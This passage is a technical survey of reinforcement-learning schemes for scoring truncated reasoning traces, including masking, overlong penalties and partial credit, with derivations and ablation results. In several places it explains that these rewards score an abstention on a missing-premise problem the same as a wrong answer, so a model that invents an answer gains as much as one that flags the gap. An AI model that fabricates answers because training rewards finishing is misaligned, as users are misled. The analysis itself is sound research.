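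Whether failures score 0 or −1 matters with a length penalty, although it made no difference under a plain binary reward. If a developer keeps the same penalty but scores wrong answers 0, a correct trace that finishes on the last allowed token totals 0, the same as a short wrong answer. The example configuration in NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL*, a guide to another implementation, rescales rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 1].

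*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a correct answer 1, an incorrect one 0 and an overlong trace −1, then adds a separate length reward. Without the length reward, the average in the group of eight is zero, so correct traces get +1.15, truncated ones −1.15 and the two wrong answers 0.

The soft penalty has largely replaced masking in *DAPO*'s own software. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for DAPO in the training library DAPO runs on, omits this masking, called overlong filtering, because its purpose overlaps with the penalty's.

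### When a wrong answer gets a positive advantage

In a group with four wrong traces, four truncated traces and no correct ones, a plain binary reward gives all eight the same score, so the model learns nothing from the group. With the soft penalty, the wrong answers score −1 and the truncated traces −2. The average is −1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each wrong answer gets an advantage of +1. The update reinforces the wrong answers because they finished. An abstention in place of a wrong answer would also get +1.

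This directly discourages the model from working until the budget runs out, even on problems it never solves, where the plain reward gives no signal. It would apply to a missing-premise problem whatever answer the dataset listed. It teaches the model to stop but not what to say, since a model that invents a sprint length after 300 tokens benefits as much as one that says the length is missing.

*DAPO* never makes this update, because its dynamic sampling discards groups without a correct answer. The example configuration in verl also filters by accuracy, but a developer can filter by reward instead. That may keep these groups, because the two kinds of failure have different rewards. NVIDIA's version keeps every group whose rewards have a standard deviation above zero. If it computes the standard deviation after applying the length penalty, it keeps the group of four and four.

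Even with the filter on, a wrong answer can end up with a positive advantage in a group that does contain a correct one. For c correct, w short wrong and t truncated traces, a wrong answer beats the average when

$$\frac{c - w - 2t}{c + w + t} < -1, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad t > 2c$$

So a wrong answer gets a positive advantage whenever truncated traces outnumber correct ones by more than two to one. In a group with one correct trace, three wrong and four truncated, the advantages are +2.32, +0.26 and −0.77 respectively. Hard problems and tight budgets produce such groups, where the update favours a quick guess or an abstention over the group's average trace. If wrong answers score 0 and truncated ones −1, truncated traces need only outnumber correct ones.

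### Penalties on traces that finish

The soft penalty can also give correct answers a negative advantage. Suppose six traces are correct and short, one is correct at 18,432 tokens, and one is wrong. The long correct trace gets a reward of 0.5, which is below the average of 0.69, so its normalized advantage is −0.28.

*Think Twice* (2026), the technical report for the model Metis-1.6, works out when correct traces get a negative advantage under a different length reward. A correct trace earns 1 if it is no longer than the median correct trace in its group and 0.5 if it is longer, while a wrong trace earns 0. If half the correct traces earn 1, the group's average reward is 0.75 times the share of correct traces. When more than two thirds of the group is correct, this average exceeds 0.5, so every longer correct trace has a negative advantage. *Think Twice* raises any negative advantage of a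 correct trace to zero.

Developers also have to decide how length should affect the score of traces that fail. This matters for abstention, because a model that abstains as soon as it spots a gap produces about the shortest trace possible. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compares giving a length reward to every answer with giving it only to correct answers. When every answer gets the length reward, a short wrong answer can earn about as much as a long correct one. Limiting the reward to correct answers worked better in the paper's experiments.

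*ERR+* (2026) keeps half of the incentive. It measures how many standard deviations a trace's length is from the group average and converts this to a score λ between −1 and 1, which is positive for shorter traces. A correct trace gets λ, and an incorrect one gets the smaller of λ and 0. In the group of eight, if finished traces have 2,000 tokens, truncated ones have 8,000 and the sensitivity setting is 1, the length term would be +0.65 for correct traces, 0 for finished wrong ones and −0.86 for truncated ones. The cap at 0 is there to stop short wrong answers from earning a bonus, and it also stops early abstentions from earning one.

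On problems of middling difficulty, *GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025) penalises length among the correct traces if they are in the majority, and among the incorrect ones otherwise. The group of eight has three correct traces, so only the other five could lose points for length.

### Truncating traces on purpose

Some developers use truncation to shorten a model's reasoning. *Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a model's answers grew longer during training on easy problems, where every trace in a group is correct. All the advantages are then zero, so the reward does not encourage longer answers. The researchers think the model learns from hard problems to use words like "wait" and "however", which begin new stretches of reasoning, and then carries the habit over to problems that don't need it.

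Their method, Dynamic Outlier Truncation, lets every trace run first and then looks for groups in which all traces are correct. In those groups it computes a cutoff from the lengths:

$$T(q) = \lfloor \mu_L + 3\sigma_L \rfloor$$

where μ_L and σ_L are the average and standard deviation of the lengths in the group. The software cuts any trace that exceeds the cutoff by at least 32 tokens, then scores it again. If the cut removes the answer, the reward falls from 1 to 0.

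Wu and colleagues sampled 32 traces per problem. If 31 of them were 2,000 tokens long and one was 8,000, the average would be about 2,188 tokens, the standard deviation 1,044, and the cutoff, three standard deviations above the average, 5,319. Applying the cutoff would change the long trace's advantage from zero to −5.57 and each of the others' from zero to +0.18. The method needs groups of at least 11 traces. In a smaller group, such as one of eight, no trace can be more than three standard deviations above the average, whatever the lengths are.

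This scores truncation as failure only when the model demonstrably didn't need the extra tokens. It doesn't affect hard or unsolvable problems, because their groups are never all correct. It also changes nothing in the group with three correct, two wrong and three truncated answers.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, give every trace a score of 1 if it is correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens, and 0 otherwise. They also drop the KL penalty and don't subtract the group average or divide by the standard deviation. This leaves ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own short, correct answers. In the group of eight, the three correct traces each have a weight of 1 if they are short enough, and the other five have a weight of 0.

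Zhao and colleagues argue that the usual group comparison penalises traces that would have been right but ran slightly over, and that their simplified method avoids this. The method removes the direct penalty, but it still makes those traces less likely, because probabilities must add up to one and the update makes correct traces more likely. When every trace takes part in the update, subtracting a baseline changes the update's noise but not its expected direction. Apart from how it weights traces of different lengths, the simplified method therefore still pushes the model towards higher p × a, with the full pressure to finish. Masking before the average also gives truncated traces a weight of zero, but it removes them from the comparison, while the simplified method counts them as failures.

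A low limit also makes correct traces rare, which distorts the ordinary group advantage. *TRiMS* (2026) points out that when advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, their squares add up to the same total in every group that has both correct and wrong traces. In a group of eight the total is 8, whether three traces are correct or only one. A single correct trace among eight gets +2.65, so one lucky short answer can change the model a lot. *TRiMS* divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. If the batch's standard deviation were 0.5, the lone correct trace would get +1.75 and each failure −0.25.

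### Credit for unfinished work

A truncated trace can also keep credit for what it completed. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* puts three separate problems into one prompt. The model solves them in order within a shared budget of 8,000 tokens, and the accuracy reward is the number of correct answers divided by three. The software finds and checks each answer separately, so an unfinished third solution doesn't remove credit for the first two.

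The paper gives an example with four traces, all truncated before they finish the set:

| Trace | Correct answers before the cut | Accuracy reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Second | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Third | 2 | 2/3 | +1/3 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

If each trace contained only one problem and every trace were cut off before its answer, all the traces would get the same score. Here, training reinforces the third trace and discourages the first. The scheme can't be combined with overlong filtering, which would discard all four traces. It also fails if the budget is too small for even the first answer, or if every trace has the same number of correct answers.

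The shared budget puts a price on reasoning without any explicit length penalty. If extra work on one problem raises its chance of success by Δp but prevents the model from finishing other problems, with success probabilities p_k, the expected accuracy reward changes by

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\Big(\Delta p - \sum_k p_k\Big)$$

If the first of three problems lacks a premise and has no answer that the verifier would accept, further work on it has a Δp of zero and lowers the reward whenever it displaces a later answer. A model that says what is missing after 200 tokens and moves on has nearly the whole budget left for the other two problems, but so does a model that makes up an answer after 200 tokens. If the dataset does list an answer, the made-up one might even be right. The incentive also depends on the order of the problems. If the faulty problem comes last, working on it until the cutoff doesn't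 lower the reward, because there are no later answers to displace.

Credit for a single unfinished solution requires an estimate of where it was heading. In Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*, the model answers questions by searching in several turns. After each turn, the software draws at random which unfinished searches to continue, with better odds for the more promising ones. Those it doesn't draw stop early because computing power is limited, so a zero for them would record the trainer's choice and not the model's failure. Zhang and colleagues score them by how likely the model finds the reference answer at the point where it stopped:

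$$s = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log \pi(a_j \mid h, a_{<j})\Big)$$

Here a_1 to a_L are the tokens of the reference answer, h is the search so far, and π gives the model's probability for each token. The score s is the average probability per token (a geometric mean), which is higher than the probability of the whole answer. If a four-token answer scores 0.5, the model would produce the full answer only about 6% of the time. The reward is half of s for the first 150 training steps and all of s for the last 50. The researchers suggest that halving the reward early on keeps the model from getting too much credit for incomplete work. This schedule did better than giving zero, half of s or all of s throughout.

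If each truncated trace in the group of eight scored 0.6, its halved reward would be 0.3. The advantages would then be +1.24 for correct traces, −1.18 for wrong ones and −0.45 for truncated ones. With the full reward of 0.6, the advantages would be the same as in the earlier bootstrapping example, where truncated traces have an advantage of zero.

*TRACE* (2026) uses a similar measure to credit individual turns. It uses a frozen copy of the starting model to estimate how likely the reference answer is after each turn, and values the turn by how much it closes the initial gap. Freezing the copy keeps the measure stable as the model in training changes. Turns that found useful evidence can then earn credit even if the search fails.

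Both methods need a reference answer, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation. A missing-premise problem has no reference answer, unless the dataset wrongly keeps the old one. In that case, traces heading towards the old answer of 540 metres get partial credit, and a trace that has begun to include doubts about the question would probably score lower.

### Abstaining scores the same as being wrong

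These schemes score a finished trace only on whether its final answer matches the reference and, in some cases, on its length. An abstention therefore gets the same score as a wrong answer of the same length. Where length counts, an early abstention can score higher than a long wrong answer, but a guess as short as the abstention scores the same if it is wrong and higher if it is right.

The table applies each scheme to a group with three correct traces, one wrong, one abstaining and three truncated. All the finished traces are short enough to avoid length penalties. The entries are advantages, except for on-policy fine-tuning, where they are weights, and the scheme with three problems per trace, where they are the rewards for each problem.

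| Scheme | Correct | Wrong | Abstaining | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain binary reward | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Masking before the average | +0.82 | −1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Masking after the average | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Conditional masking, ρ = 0.3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.54 on average, −0.77 if caught looping |
| Soft overlong penalty | +1.23 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.04 |
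| Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | +1.15 | 0 | 0 | −1.15 |
| Dynamic Outlier Truncation | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| On-policy fine-tuning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated value of 0.6, halved | +1.24 | −1.18 | −1.18 | −0.45 |
| Estimated value of 0.6, in full | +1.03 | −1.55 | −1.55 | 0 |
| Three problems per trace | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 for the unfinished problem |

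## Controlled training experiments on truncated traces

If the derivations are right, scoring truncated traces as wrong should train a model to finish, and masking them should weaken that effect. Several teams have tested this with ablations, which are sets of training runs that differ in one component. Most judge the results by accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems a year, each with a whole-number answer.

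AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so teams let the model attempt each one many times and average the results. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang et al., 2025) reports that this average still has a standard deviation of 1.2 points with 32 attempts per problem and 0.7 points with 64. For the difference between two models' scores, the standard deviation is √2 times as large, or about 1.7 points with 32 attempts and 1.0 with 64. These figures cover only the randomness in sampling answers, and two training runs with identical settings can also produce models of different quality.

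### The DAPO additions

The best-known numbers come from *DAPO*. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, a model that had only been pretrained, with a budget of 20,480 tokens. They added their techniques one at a time and averaged AIME 2024 accuracy over 32 attempts:

| Set-up | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + overlong filtering | 36 |
| + a looser limit on raising token probabilities | 38 |
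| + soft overlong penalty | 41 |
| + averaging the loss over all tokens | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

Filtering seems to add six points, about three and a half times the sampling noise, and the soft penalty seems to add three, less than twice the noise. The team added the techniques only in this order, so the table can't show how much filtering would add to a run that already had the others. The paper doesn't report a truncation rate.

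A bigger problem with reading the table from top to bottom is that, according to verl's documentation, most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, ran without overlong filtering. The plus signs therefore can't all mean that a row keeps everything above it, because filtering must have been removed at some row. If it was removed when the soft penalty was added, the step from 38 to 41 compares the penalty with filtering. If it was removed one row earlier, that step compares the penalty with plain scoring, and the looser limit raised accuracy from 30 to 38 without filtering. Only the step from 30 to 36 means the same thing in both cases, and the final 50 is not evidence for filtering.

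The same documentation lists later reproduction runs, which give some idea of how much these scores vary. Without dynamic sampling or averaging over all tokens, the reproduction reached 44%, compared with 41% in the paper. With averaging over all tokens it reached 50%, compared with 42%, and with the full recipe it reached 52%, compared with 50%. Dynamic sampling therefore added eight points in the paper and two in the reproduction. The 44% run used different hardware and an older software version from the other two, which may explain some of this difference. Still, a three-point gain from the soft penalty is hard to rely on when two versions of nominally the same setup differ by two to eight points.

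### When masking lets truncation grow

The Skywork team (He et al.) ran the cleanest comparison of masking methods. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using 16 traces per problem and a budget of about 8,000 tokens. Roughly 40% of traces initially hit that limit. One run had no mask, one masked truncated traces before computing the group average, and one masked them afterwards.

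| Version | Truncation rate | Accuracy among finished traces | Accuracy over all traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | Fell fastest | Dropped sharply early on | Rose |
| Masking after the average | Fell more slowly | Dropped sharply early on | Rose |
| Masking before the average | Rose | Rose | Fell |

The algebra in the previous section predicts this order. Masking before the average removes the pressure to finish, and the model trained this way finished fewer problems. It got better at the ones it finished but worse overall.

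That improvement among finished traces gave no accuracy advantage when the Skywork team tested the three models on AIME 2024 with 32,000 tokens, enough for nearly every response to finish. All three had the same accuracy. The team suggests that the model trained with masking before the average may have learned less because the rising truncation rate left fewer usable traces in each batch. In the corresponding stage of the main run, which used no mask, plain scoring also cut the average response on AIME 2024 from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 with no loss of accuracy. The team left masking out of its final recipe.

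*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the failure with PPO, training Qwen3.5-9B to write programs for open-ended problems with a budget of 32,768 tokens and batches of 512 traces. If truncated traces are excluded when training both the model and PPO's value network, the value network learns to predict the average reward of finished traces. This is the PPO equivalent of masking before the average. With this masking, the truncation rate climbed towards 100%. Reward among finished traces kept improving, but overall reward stayed low.

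Zhou and colleagues then masked truncated traces only in the model's update, so the value network still learned from them. This corresponds to masking after the average and, according to their derivation, leaves the same residual pressure to finish. It produced the highest overall reward of the three versions. With plain scoring, which had worked well for the Skywork team, reward collapsed repeatedly.

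On other tasks this partial mask had mixed results. The scores below are the best that each run reached in validation:

| Task | Budget in tokens | Plain PPO | PPO with the partial mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (FrontierCS) | 32,768 | 12.90 | 13.91 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 8,192 | 64.06 | 60.73 |
| Answering questions by searching | 4,096 | 39.48 | 41.74 |

The masked run on mathematics eventually collapsed. When the team repeated the programming run with the partial mask, using different starting values for the value network, two of the three runs also collapsed. An ablation with one run per setting could easily have included either the run that didn't collapse or one that did.

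### Filtering under larger budgets

The AceReason team tested filtering while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a budget of 8,000 tokens, then 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000. At each stage, two runs started from the same model. One filtered out truncated traces, and the other gave them a negative reward. In the first stages, filtering produced the better model, which the team used as the starting point for the next stage.

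At 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of traces initially ran out, filtering clearly helped. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, the model trained without filtering was better:

| Benchmark | Filtered, 32K test | Unfiltered, 32K test | Filtered, 64K test | Unfiltered, 64K test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
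| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The AIME scores are averages over 64 attempts, so sampling noise in the difference between two models is about one point on AIME 2024. The gap there is 1.2 points in the 32K test and 0.6 in the 64K test, and neither is good evidence that filtering did harm. The gap of about three points on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, looks more substantial, but that average uses only eight attempts and the paper gives no standard deviation for it. It's also a little strange that the largest effect is in programming, since this stage trained the model only on mathematics. The filtered model scored lower in all eight comparisons, but they are not independent because they come from a single pair of models.

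The 64K test checked a claim about DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter programming model whose developers had reported that filtering helps a model use a longer budget than it had in training. The unfiltered model scored higher at 64,000 tokens on every benchmark, and the AceReason team concludes that its findings contrast with DeepCoder's. The final scores support that conclusion, but the filtered model gained slightly more from the extra tokens on three of the four benchmarks, including AIME 2024 (2.2 points against 1.6) and AIME 2025 (2.2 against 1.3). Filtering could therefore make a model better at using extra tokens, as DeepCoder's developers claimed, but worse overall, though the differences are too small to settle this.

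The result at 8,000 tokens is harder to reconcile with Skywork's. Both teams trained models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with about the same budget and tested them with 32,000 tokens, but only one found a benefit. The AceReason team used fairly easy questions at this stage, mostly ones that DeepSeek-R1 answers in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. The team doesn't say whether it masked before or after computing the average, a choice that made a large difference in Skywork's runs.

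In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues also found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as the budget grows. They trained Qwen3-8B and its pretrained-only version with budgets of 8,000, 16,000 and 20,000 tokens. Filtering gave substantial gains at 8,000 tokens and little at 20,000. At 20,000 tokens, filtered models wrote longer responses than unfiltered ones, as the algebra would suggest. At 8,000, the researchers report that filtered models wrote shorter ones, the opposite of what the Skywork team saw. The paper attributes this to filtering encouraging concise answers when the limit is short, but doesn't identify what in the update would do that.

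The same researchers found that many of the traces truncated at 20,000 tokens were repeating themselves and failing to stop. At 8,000 tokens, more of the truncated traces were long but still coherent. In the model that had already had further training, the share of truncated traces stuck in repetition grew over the course of training without filtering, but fell and stayed low with it. The researchers take this as a sign that filtering protects the model's ability to end a response.

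Filtering may reduce looping, but the measure is the share of truncated traces that loop, which can also fall because more sound traces are truncated. Suppose 100 traces run out of tokens and 60 of them are stuck in loops. If filtering causes another 100 sound traces to run out, the share falls from 60% to 30% with the number of loops unchanged. This is plausible because filtered models did write longer responses at 20,000 tokens. Counting loops per thousand sampled traces would settle whether filtering reduces looping.

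### How much to mask

Masking can be limited to some of the truncated traces. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and compared no masking, masking every truncated trace, and a conditional mask. The conditional mask leaves traces detected as repetitive unmasked and masks only a set proportion of the other truncated traces. Their default budget was 8,000 tokens.

Under masking, accuracy rose quickly, fell back and then settled. Masking more traces made the peak earlier and lower. Responses also grew faster and ended up closer to the token limit. Masking 30% of the traces produced about as much growth as masking all of them. The conditional mask avoided the rapid decline that followed complete masking and finished with higher accuracy than either alternative.

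A comparison made early in training would therefore have favoured the wrong method. This could explain some of the disagreement between papers, because a team that stops training while the masked run is near its peak may see a benefit that would have disappeared a few hundred steps later.

The same paper's headline scores are weaker evidence about masking, because the full method also chooses the sampling temperature differently. On LiveCodeBench v6, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the full method and a 4,000-token limit scored 37.7%, compared with 35.9% for the team's version of DAPO. With 8,000 tokens at test time, the scores were 38.7% and 36.3%. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, doubling the test budget raised the full method's score from 23.3% to 24.0% but left DAPO's at 20.4%, presumably because its answers already fitted into 4,000 tokens. This mildly supports DeepCoder's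 idea that masking helps a model use a larger token budget, but the difference in temperature could also explain it.

Heavy masking can also stop training. *What Broke & Why* describes a run in which a large fraction of the traces were legitimately long and regularly hit the limit. Masking them discarded most of the batch and left too few traces in each group for their rewards to differ, so the advantages vanished and the reward went flat. The cause was not visible in the loss. A larger budget fixed the problem by letting the good long traces finish. This is a practitioner's account with no matched comparison, but the failure follows directly from how masking before the average works.

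### Penalties instead of masks

The soft overlong penalty has done worse outside *DAPO* than in it. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for more than 3,000 steps, using plain GRPO and a total budget of about 16,000 tokens per trace. The model reached 55% on AIME 2024. A second run, which added DAPO's penalty over the last 4,000 tokens of the budget, levelled off at 50%. The two runs separated only after about 2,000 steps. Entropy, which measures how varied the model's choice of next token is, fell to between 0.5 and 0.6 with the penalty and stayed around 1.2 to 1.4 without it. He, Qu and colleagues conclude that the penalty pushed the model towards short answers before it had explored what worked.

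This result is puzzling because few traces should have been long enough to be penalized. Even without the penalty, the average response had shrunk from 7,000 or 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 by step 1,000, while the penalty starts at about 11,000 tokens. One possible explanation is the division by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight traces are all correct and one is long enough to lose 0.1 points. Because that is the only difference in the group, the division inflates it, and the long trace gets an advantage of −2.65, exactly what it would have got for being the only wrong answer. Dynamic sampling removes groups in which every trace is correct, and *JustRL* doesn't use it. But *DAPO* added its penalty before dynamic sampling and still reported a gain, so this can't fully explain why the two teams got opposite results. Their experiments also differ in model size, starting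 point and length of training.

A length penalty did more damage in a task outside mathematics and programming. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trains a model to use information in documents it has not seen before, and scores responses by how many items on a checklist they satisfy. The penalty began at 8,000 tokens and rose until the reward reached zero at 16,000. It cut the average reasoning length from 10,481 tokens to 4,012 and the score from 24.60 to 20.91, which is below the 22.8 the model had scored before reinforcement learning.

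Plain truncation is a length penalty, and models respond to it. In *PAEC*, the truncation rate quickly fell from about a tenth and stayed low for the rest of training. *DLER* (2025) uses only a token limit to shorten responses. The model cut its token use rapidly at first, then gradually lengthened its responses until they used the full budget, as should happen when the reward has no per-token penalty.

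The limit also had a drawback in that experiment. On a substantial fraction of problems, all 16 traces scored zero, mainly because they had all exceeded the limit. Later in training, every trace was correct on nearly 40% of the problems in a batch. The researchers discarded both kinds of group and sampled replacements, as *DAPO* does.

### Whether a tight budget does lasting harm

A model trained to be brief under a tight length limit might be worse at reasoning at length later, but the experiments have produced conflicting results.

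The Skywork team compared two runs, one with a budget of 16,000 tokens throughout and one with 8,000 for the first 540 steps and 16,000 after that. When the second run's budget increased, its response length and accuracy immediately began to rise, and it caught up with the first run within about 500 steps. Both converged to about 60% on AIME 2024.

The AceReason team found that starting with a tight token budget could improve later training. Training at 8,000 tokens lowered the model's AIME 2025 score from 48.4 to 44.6. But when training continued at 16,000 tokens, this model reached 56.7, while one that had skipped the first stage levelled off at 51.8. The researchers suspect that the tight budget forced the model to compress the long-winded style it had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Extending the 8,000-token stage from 1,200 to 2,300 steps brought no further benefit, and the model later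 scored 54.8.

In Li and colleagues' programming experiments, a small initial limit reduced the length and variety of the model's responses, and the damage remained after they raised the limit. The damage was worse with tighter limits and longer training, and past a certain point the model barely recovered. Li and colleagues started with instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, whose responses tend to grow during training, while the other two teams started with models that wrote too much. A tight limit may help when responses contain padding and do harm when they don't, but no one has tested this directly.

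### Sound reasoning or loops

*Part I* suggests a way to reconcile the results on filtering. Under a tight budget, many truncated traces contain sound reasoning that needed more room, so penalising them misleads the model and filtering helps. Under a generous budget, most truncated traces are loops that deserve a penalty, so filtering does nothing useful or lets bad habits survive. The filtering results look like this:

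| Experiment | Task | Budget | Effect of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Part I* | Maths | 8K | Substantial gain |
| *Part I* | Maths | 20K | Little |
| AceReason | Maths | 8K | Clear gain |
| AceReason | Maths | 16K | Smaller gain |
| AceReason | Maths | 24K | Almost none |
| AceReason | Maths | 32K | Slight loss |
| Skywork | Maths | 8K | None when tested at 32K |
| *DAPO* | Maths | 20K | Gain of 6 points |
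| Li and colleagues | Programming | 8K | Faster rise, lower peak |
| *EasyPPO*, partial mask | Maths | 8K | Loss of 3.3 points, then collapse |
| *EasyPPO*, partial mask | Programming | 32K | Gain of 1.0 point, unstable |

The idea fits the two studies that varied only the budget, but it doesn't fit the others nearly as well. Skywork's starting model averaged 12,500 tokens on AIME 2024 when it had room, so a limit of 8,000 must have cut off plenty of sound reasoning, yet masking brought no benefit. *EasyPPO* found the opposite pattern, with masking causing a loss at 8,000 tokens and a small gain at 32,000. *DAPO* reports a six-point gain at a budget where *Part I* found almost none, even though *DAPO* also notes that very long traces were often gibberish. In *What Broke & Why*, the truncated traces were sound, but masking them stalled the run.

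There is also a simpler explanation for the cases that do fit. A larger budget means fewer truncated traces, and filtering can't do much when there is little to filter. Zhou and colleagues put a bound on this. For a fixed baseline, removing truncated traces changes the expected update by at most

$$2\,\Gamma\,P(\text{truncated})$$

where Γ is the largest contribution that any single trace can make. At a truncation rate of 30% the bound is 0.6Γ, and at 1% it is 0.02Γ. Filtering would therefore fade out at 24,000 tokens whether the remaining truncated traces were brilliant or gibberish. The experiments that varied the budget don't give truncation rates for the larger ones, so they can't separate the quality of truncated traces from their number.

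The quality of the traces probably matters to some extent. Penalising a loop seems less misleading than penalising a nearly finished proof, and Li and colleagues got their most stable runs from a mask that spares some long traces and keeps the penalty on detected loops. But that mask also covers fewer traces than complete masking, which could explain its stability. A proper test would keep the budget fixed, generate continuations to find out which truncated traces would have reached a correct answer, and compare a run that masks only those traces with a run that masks only the loops.

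The best-supported finding so far is that truncation can grow out of control when truncated traces are excluded from both the comparison and the update. Two teams observed this with different algorithms, different models, and budgets of 8,000 and 32,768 tokens. In both cases, a derivation explains the result.

### Few runs, and no count of abstentions

Most of these comparisons appear to rest on one training run per setting, which is risky, as the repeated runs in *EasyPPO* show. The models are small, mostly between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, and the largest, in *DAPO*, has 32 billion. Larger models may loop less, or have less trouble fitting their reasoning into the budget. Nearly all the tasks are mathematics or programming. The two exceptions are *EasyPPO*'s test of its partial mask on a search task and *Learning to Learn from Context*'s test of a length penalty.

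For missing-premise problems, a more important limitation is that these experiments measure accuracy and length on problems that have answers, and none counts how often a model declines to answer. When Skywork's responses on AIME shrank by more than half, the model might also have become quicker to point out a missing condition, or quicker to invent one, but AIME scores can't show which. The closest measurement is in *Learning to Learn from Context*, where reinforcement learning raised the failure rate by about 2% on checklist items that require the model not to make things up. However, that result compares the model before and after training, not two ways of scoring a truncated trace.

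## Reports from full training runs

Developers who publish a model often describe how they scored truncated traces and what they saw during training, and some also record what failed. But a developer who makes dozens of choices in one run can't tell which mattered. A strong final model shows that its scoring rule didn't prevent good results, but not that the rule helped. Benchmark scores are also noisy. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), from Microsoft, reports that averages over five attempts at AIME 2025 can differ by 5 to 10 percentage points between two evaluations of the same model.

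### rStar2-Agent

*rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems using Python. The model reasons, runs code, reads the result and continues reasoning. The team scores answers with the usual binary reward of 1 or 0.

Early in development, the team tried overlong filtering, which brought no benefit and raised the share of overlong traces. They suggest that many of these traces were repeating themselves, and that without negative feedback the model had no signal to stop. They therefore kept truncated traces in the update and scored them as failures. They call the reward for these traces negative, but their formula sets it to 0, which gives a negative advantage only when another trace in the group is correct.

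The main run began with a budget of 8,000 tokens. Over the first 300 steps, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to 4,000. The truncation rate rose above 10% several times, and each time the model adjusted and the rate fell again. The derivations predict this correction on problems the model can sometimes solve. Problems it never solves don't train it to finish, which may be why the rate settled at around 10% instead of falling to zero. Rewards and test scores had levelled off by then, so the team raised the budget to 12,000 tokens, and both response length and scores rose again.

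The recipe's method of selecting traces may also have helped to control truncation. The software samples 32 traces per problem and trains on 16. It keeps a random half of the failures and half of the correct traces, favouring correct ones with few coding errors and clean formatting. In a separate comparison, this selection made responses considerably shorter. The paper gives no figures for the filtering trials, so it isn't clear how much of the recovery came from scoring truncated traces 0 and how much from selecting cleaner correct traces.

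### Does filtering cause repetition?

The rStar2-Agent explanation conflicts with *Part I*, where filtering reduced the share of truncated traces that were stuck in repetition. The results may differ because rStar2-Agent measured the share of all traces that ran too long, which can rise even as the share of truncated traces stuck in repetition falls.

The rise in overlong traces may also have been unrelated to repetition. Shang and colleagues describe filtering as discarding truncated traces entirely. If their software discarded them before computing the group average, truncation should have increased, as it did in the Skywork and *EasyPPO* experiments.

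The tasks also differ. rStar2-Agent started with a budget of 8,000 tokens. *Part I* found fewer loops among truncated traces at that budget than at 20,000. However, rStar2-Agent's traces contain code and program output, which makes repetition harder to define. The rStar2-Agent team also tried selecting fewer of the correct traces that repeated themselves, which they identified with the Phi-4 report's method of counting recurring sequences of words. This hurt the model's scores. The method had flagged useful checks, such as running nearly the same code twice with different inputs.

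Li and colleagues found that masking more traces made responses lose variety faster and end up less varied. This fits the idea that masking lets unwanted behaviors persist, though low variety across responses isn't the same as repetition within one response.

### The argument against masking

The practitioner kalomaze makes the most forceful case against masking in the blog post *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*. Nobody filters out a finished model's overlong responses before they reach users, so kalomaze argues that training should count every kind of response the model produces. If some are masked, the model improves on a selected subset, and its performance on the full set can get worse.

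The next premise is that the masked traces aren't a random subset. Harder problems usually need longer reasoning, so masking long traces removes more of the training signal from hard problems than from easy ones. Unlike a soft overlong penalty, masking also gives the model no reason to avoid overlong traces, which is why kalomaze objects to verl's remark that the two overlap. The DAPO version adds a second bias because it includes truncated traces in the group average but leaves them out of the update.

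kalomaze concludes that developers should keep truncated traces as failures, use the soft penalty alone, or first fine-tune the model on shorter traces.

The premise that masking removes the pressure to finish is correct for masking before the average is taken, but masking afterward leaves some of that pressure. The remaining pressure comes from the inconsistency that kalomaze counts as a second bias. Masking after the average did better than masking before it in the Skywork and *EasyPPO* experiments.

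The post includes the defence that a soft penalty used with the mask may make overlong traces so rare that the mask almost never applies, and the training subset becomes nearly the same as the full set. kalomaze replies that the penalty may be too weak to do this, and that many public implementations leave it out.

A better defence of masking is that users often give a model more tokens than it had in training, so scoring truncated traces as wrong also creates a mismatch between training and use. Shang and colleagues, for example, trained with at most 12,000 tokens and tested with 30,000. Masking a truncated trace after calculating the group's average reward gives it an advantage of zero, as if its reward equalled that average. That is a reasonable guess for a sound but unfinished solution, but far too high for a trace stuck in a loop.

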